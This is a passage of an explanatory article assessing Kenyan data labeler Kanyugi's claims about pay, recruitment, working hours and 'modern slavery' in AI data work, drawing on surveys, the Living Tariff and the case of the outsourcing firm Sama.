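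On 12 June the conference adopted Convention No. 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The treaty covers pay, safety, social security, algorithmic management and the correct classification of workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). It applies to everyone who works through a digital platform, whatever their employment status, according to EZA's *114th ILO Conference adopts Convention on platform work* (2026). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026) lists data work among the kinds of work the treaty covers.

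Kanyugi's work on Remotasks would fit that description. His shifts at CloudFactory might not, because an outsourcing firm with its own office is not obviously a digital platform. The treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so a Kenyan labeler who loses an account in 2026 can't yet rely on the treaty.

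## What does he argue about the AI industry, and how well does the evidence support it?

Kanyugi criticizes the AI industry for how it treats the people who prepare its data. His central claim is that companies can pay badly because workers are so easy to replace. His published interviews don't discuss whether AI systems are safe or aligned with human interests.

### Is recruiting cheaper than paying?

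When the association launched, Kanyugi told Computer Weekly that employers have little reason to raise pay, or even to pay what they owe, because when frustrated workers leave, the companies "already have someone in the pipeline". In an investigation for the Kenyan news outlet Africa Uncensored, Arends and Cleary examined how microtask platforms recruit workers. Kanyugi went further with them, saying that "it's cheaper to do recruitment than it is to pay people" for real work.

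He has done this recruiting himself, as a trainer for at least five platforms. He said Kenya alone had more than 100 trainers, and each had to bring 100 people into their boot camps every week, which makes more than 10,000 recruits a week. Most earned nothing for their first month's work. Perhaps 10 in 100 stayed, and the trainer then had to find another 100.

A full year at that rate would mean 520,000 recruits, more than half the young Kenyans who enter the labor market annually. The tenth who stayed would be 52,000 people. Kanyugi doesn't name the company or the period, so the figure makes more sense as a target or a peak than as an average. Kinyua remembers that about 30 in every 100 trainees got the chance to work. Both rates could be right if, of every 100 trainees, 30 start work and 10 stay.

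Pay per task explains why a platform might want so many people. It pays nothing to workers who have no tasks, so a large pool costs it little. A large pool also lets it take on a big order quickly. If clients can use what recruits produce in their unpaid first month, turnover also gives the platform some free labor. If 100 recruits each did ten usable hours, the platform would get 1,000 hours of work and pay only for a trainer.

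The saving could also be much smaller than that. Beginners make more mistakes, so their work needs more checking, and some early tasks may be only practice. A trainer sees the recruitment quotas but not the company's accounts, and no platform has published figures that would show how much it saves.

The best outside evidence concerns Mindrift, a platform owned by the data company Toloka. Arends and Cleary collected its job advertisements from 16 March to 19 July 2025 and found 5,770 posts in 62 countries, with only 238 different titles. Some titles differed only by a word or a punctuation mark and had identical descriptions. In July the company celebrated the 10,000th member of its online community. A South African worker there, whom Arends and Cleary call Tasneem, spent much of her day refreshing her screen, hoping for a task.

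Mindrift replied that it posts the same role in many regions because freelancers anywhere can apply. It also said that the supply of tasks varies with demand, and that it needs a large pool of contributors because they typically work only a few hours a week. Posting by region explains much of the repetition, since the posts average about 24 per title and Mindrift could have reached the total by advertising each title once in fewer than half of the 62 countries. Posting by region doesn't explain the near-identical titles.

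The advertisements show how widely Mindrift recruited, but not what recruiting cost or how many people found work. Mindrift's referral terms do support Kanyugi's claim that recruiting is cheap. The company pays a referral fee only after the new person has joined a project and delivered tasks, so someone who waits for months and gives up costs it very little. Mindrift is not known to be one of the platforms Kanyugi worked for.

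Workers with contracts and monthly salaries also hear that they are replaceable. Fairwork (2025) interviewed 32 current and recent Sama workers in Kenya and Uganda. An image annotator said that when workers raise problems, managers remind them how many other people want the job. The sample wasn't meant to be representative, and Sama had refused to allow office visits or a company-wide survey. But the pressure she describes at an outsourcing firm is the same pressure Kanyugi describes on platforms.

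### Why he thinks the minimum wage is too low

Scale AI defends its pay by comparing it with local minimum wages. Kanyugi objects to the comparison because platform workers have to cover their own costs. He told WageIndicator that $200 a month may sound like enough to live on in Kenya but doesn't go far after workers pay for insurance, internet, power and water.

He also counts education among the costs of the work. He told Computer Weekly that many jobs call for graduates with fast internet and a good computer, so workers invest heavily and then earn a few cents per task. Education is the weaker part of the argument, because CloudFactory didn't require a degree when it hired him. A degree may be a reason to expect better pay, but it isn't a cost of labeling the way a laptop is.

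Kanyugi prefers the Living Tariff, which he calls "ingenious" because it builds such costs into the minimum. *Living Wages, Living Income, Living Tariff Worldwide* (Guzi, Amanquarnor and colleagues, 2026) explains how this hourly rate is calculated. The calculation starts with what a family needs for food, housing, transport, healthcare and schooling, and assumes that a second earner covers part of it. It then adds taxes and social security contributions, including the share an employer would normally pay, as well as equipment and the unpaid hours spent on training, administration and finding work. For online workers, the equipment includes a laptop and high-speed internet, according to WageIndicator's *Living Tariff*.

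The basic rate for Nairobi is 326 shillings an hour, or about $2.50. This rate uses prices at the low end of the local range and leaves out equipment and overhead. With equipment and overhead included, the rate for a motorcycle courier is 552 shillings. Guzi and colleagues give no figure for a data labeler, but it would have to be above 326 shillings.

A labeler who waits two unpaid hours for every six hours of paid work needs to earn about 435 shillings per paid hour to average 326 shillings an hour overall.

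The basic Living Tariff is nearly four times Kenya's 2022 minimum wage of about 86 shillings an hour, although the two figures are a few years apart. A platform that had to pay that much in Kenya could move the tasks to a cheaper country or buy fewer of them. WageIndicator also sells Living Tariff data and has an interest in its adoption. None of this affects Kanyugi's simpler point that judging whether pay is enough requires first subtracting the worker's costs.

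Some offers would fail either test. Kanyugi said he had just seen a platform advertise $0.30 for 1,000 tasks. Even at one second per task, that would pay $1.08 an hour.

### The 2026 pay survey

The 2026 survey by WageIndicator and the association provides figures for this argument. According to WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya*, the association reached workers through its own channels, and 57 people responded anonymously. They were about 27 years old on average, and most had a bachelor's degree.

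The survey took place during mass layoffs. Sama had issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi that April, after Meta ended its contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*.

| Result | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs | 94% | 72% |
| Reached the Living Tariff | None | About 2 in 10 |
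| Average earnings in the previous month, from the main platform or firm | 21,850 shillings | 26,107 shillings |

Most respondents earned more than the minimum wage but very few covered their costs, which is what we would expect if Kanyugi is right. At Nairobi's basic rate, the men's average pay would cover about 80 hours of work a month and the women's 67. WageIndicator gives the average working week as 45 hours, so most people would work more than 80 hours before the end of the second week.

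Women were more likely than men to earn the minimum wage but took home less per month on average. Both can be true because the minimum-wage comparison adjusts for hours worked and the monthly averages don't. A few men who worked very long hours also raised the men's average.

The finding that most workers in the group earn the legal minimum weakens one part of the association's message. Its leaders often cite workers who earn a few cents for hours of work. Such cases may well exist, but they can't be typical of that group.

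Fairwork's findings at Sama, which don't depend on the association's survey, show a similar gap between legal and adequate pay. Sama paid more than the minimum wage, and in August 2025 it raised its lowest Kenyan salary to 30,805 shillings a month, which is above both averages in the survey. But Sama had left workers' dependents out of its estimate of food costs, and Fairwork found the salary was still below independent estimates of a living wage.

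With 57 respondents, the survey is too small to show how common any of this is among Kenyan data workers. If about half were men, "two in ten" men means five or six people. Even with random sampling, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 40 percent. The survey found no women who reach the Living Tariff, but the true share could be as high as one in ten.

It also wasn't a random sample. People with complaints may be more likely to follow an association's messages and answer its questions, while those who had already given up on data work were probably missing. Nine in ten respondents were worried about their future, which the mass layoffs that month probably help explain. The layoffs are less likely to have changed what people reported earning. WageIndicator calls the results preliminary.

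### "Modern slavery" and 20-hour days

In an AFP report carried by CTV News, Kanyugi likened pay on Remotasks to "modern slavery". He described people working "20 hours a day or six days a week", with damage to their eyesight, backs and mental health, for poor pay that might never arrive. He seems to apply the phrase to all of these conditions, not just the low pay. Screenshots that the association showed Computer Weekly document the worst cases of nonpayment, in which workers got nothing for around 20 hours of work.

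Kanyugi's account of 20-hour workdays is hearsay, at least in the version he gave WageIndicator, where he said he had "heard of" people who did three jobs at once and left their chairs only for food or the toilet. The longest days he has reported working himself were 16 hours.

Kanyugi's figure of 20 hours a day, six days a week, comes to 520 hours a month. Some men in the survey reported 229 paid hours a month, or about nine hours a day over 26 working days. They would have needed another 291 unpaid hours to reach 520, and the survey found much less unpaid work than that. Women averaged 20 unpaid hours a month, and 28 percent of men reported unpaid training, administration or contact with clients.

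Other workers also describe very long days. Kinyua said in BMZ Digital.Global's *5 Questions for…Joan Kinyua* that she worked from 2 p.m. to 3 a.m. and stayed at her screen even when there were no tasks. Edwin Mwaura, who has labeled data for eight years, told WageIndicator that some people sit for 16 or 18 hours a day. Twenty hours is best taken as an extreme that someone might reach before a deadline. The health complaints also have some support. Six in ten respondents called their work mentally exhausting, but the published results don't cover eyesight or diagnosed illness.

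"Modern slavery" is an umbrella term, and forced labor is the part of it most relevant here. The International Labour Organization's 1930 convention defines forced labor as work that someone extracts under threat of a penalty and that the worker has not offered to do voluntarily. Low pay doesn't meet this definition, and neither does taking a bad job because there is no better one.

Kanyugi's time on Remotasks doesn't appear to meet it. He signed up by choice, gave up another job to do the work and could log off. His argument about surplus labor also counts against the phrase, because a company that readily lets workers leave is not forcing them to stay. He told Arends and Cleary that the platforms' message to unhappy workers is "just leave".

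The case for the phrase is that a penalty doesn't have to be physical. The ILO lists withheld wages and excessive overtime among the warning signs of forced labor. A worker who is owed a week's pay and fears losing it if they stop is under pressure to continue.

The closest evidence concerns Sama. Some workers told Fairwork that they felt pressured to do unpaid overtime under threat of dismissal. In response, Sama changed its policy to count compulsory meetings and wellness sessions as paid time. Arends and Cleary also report that Kenyan workers cited the country's laws against forced labor in a lawsuit against Sama and Meta. These are allegations about an outsourcing firm with offices and managers, so they don't establish anything about Remotasks.

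The public evidence on platform work does not support calling it "modern slavery" in the legal sense. Using the term also lets the companies dispute the word "slavery" without answering the complaint about unpaid work. "Exploitation", the word Kanyugi used with Arets, fits his own experience better.

### Making the workers visible

Kanyugi also wants people to know that this work exists. He told WageIndicator that people who use ChatGPT or similar tools "don't realise that there's someone behind them". According to the Gig Work Podcast, he wants to reach clients and policy makers as well as the public. He told Arets that many Kenyans don't know what data labeling is either, and that growing awareness makes it easier to talk to the government and to companies.

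He is right that people do this work, but it is less clear that publicity improves their conditions. Chatbot users don't choose the firm that labeled the data, so public pressure has to work through the AI developer, which can write pay and safety rules into its contracts.

Some AI developers say they already have rules on data labelers' pay. Anthropic told AFP that it requires pay of at least $16 an hour for data labelers, more than six times the basic Living Tariff for Nairobi. OpenAI said that it has strict rules for its subcontractors on fair compensation and workplace safety, and that it acts when subcontractors break them. AFP doesn't report whether any labeler in Kenya earns Anthropic's rate.

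Sama is the best-documented case of what outside scrutiny can do. In 2023 it invited Fairwork to assess it and at first scored zero out of ten. After it made or promised 24 changes, its score rose to five. Two years later Fairwork couldn't confirm that Sama had carried out seven of those promises, and the score fell to three. Sama then agreed to 22 further changes, including the new minimum salary, which was about 2 percent higher than the old one.

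Sama's workers may also have lost their jobs because of publicity. In February 2026 some of them told two Swedish newspapers that they had seen people using the toilet and having sex in footage from Meta's smart glasses. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months later, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. Meta said that Sama didn't meet its standards, which Sama denies. A Kenyan workers' organization alleges that Meta ended the contract because the workers had spoken out, and Meta has not addressed that allegation.

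The order of events fits the allegation but doesn't prove it. Either way, Meta could end its connection with the workers by dropping the firm that employed them. This supports Kanyugi's wish to reach clients as well as outsourcing firms, but it also shows that raising awareness achieves little if the client can respond by leaving.

By November Sama was winding down and selling its assets, which it blamed on lawsuits, according to a letter to creditors reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). Once the company closes, its new minimum salary and overtime rules will no longer cover any workers.
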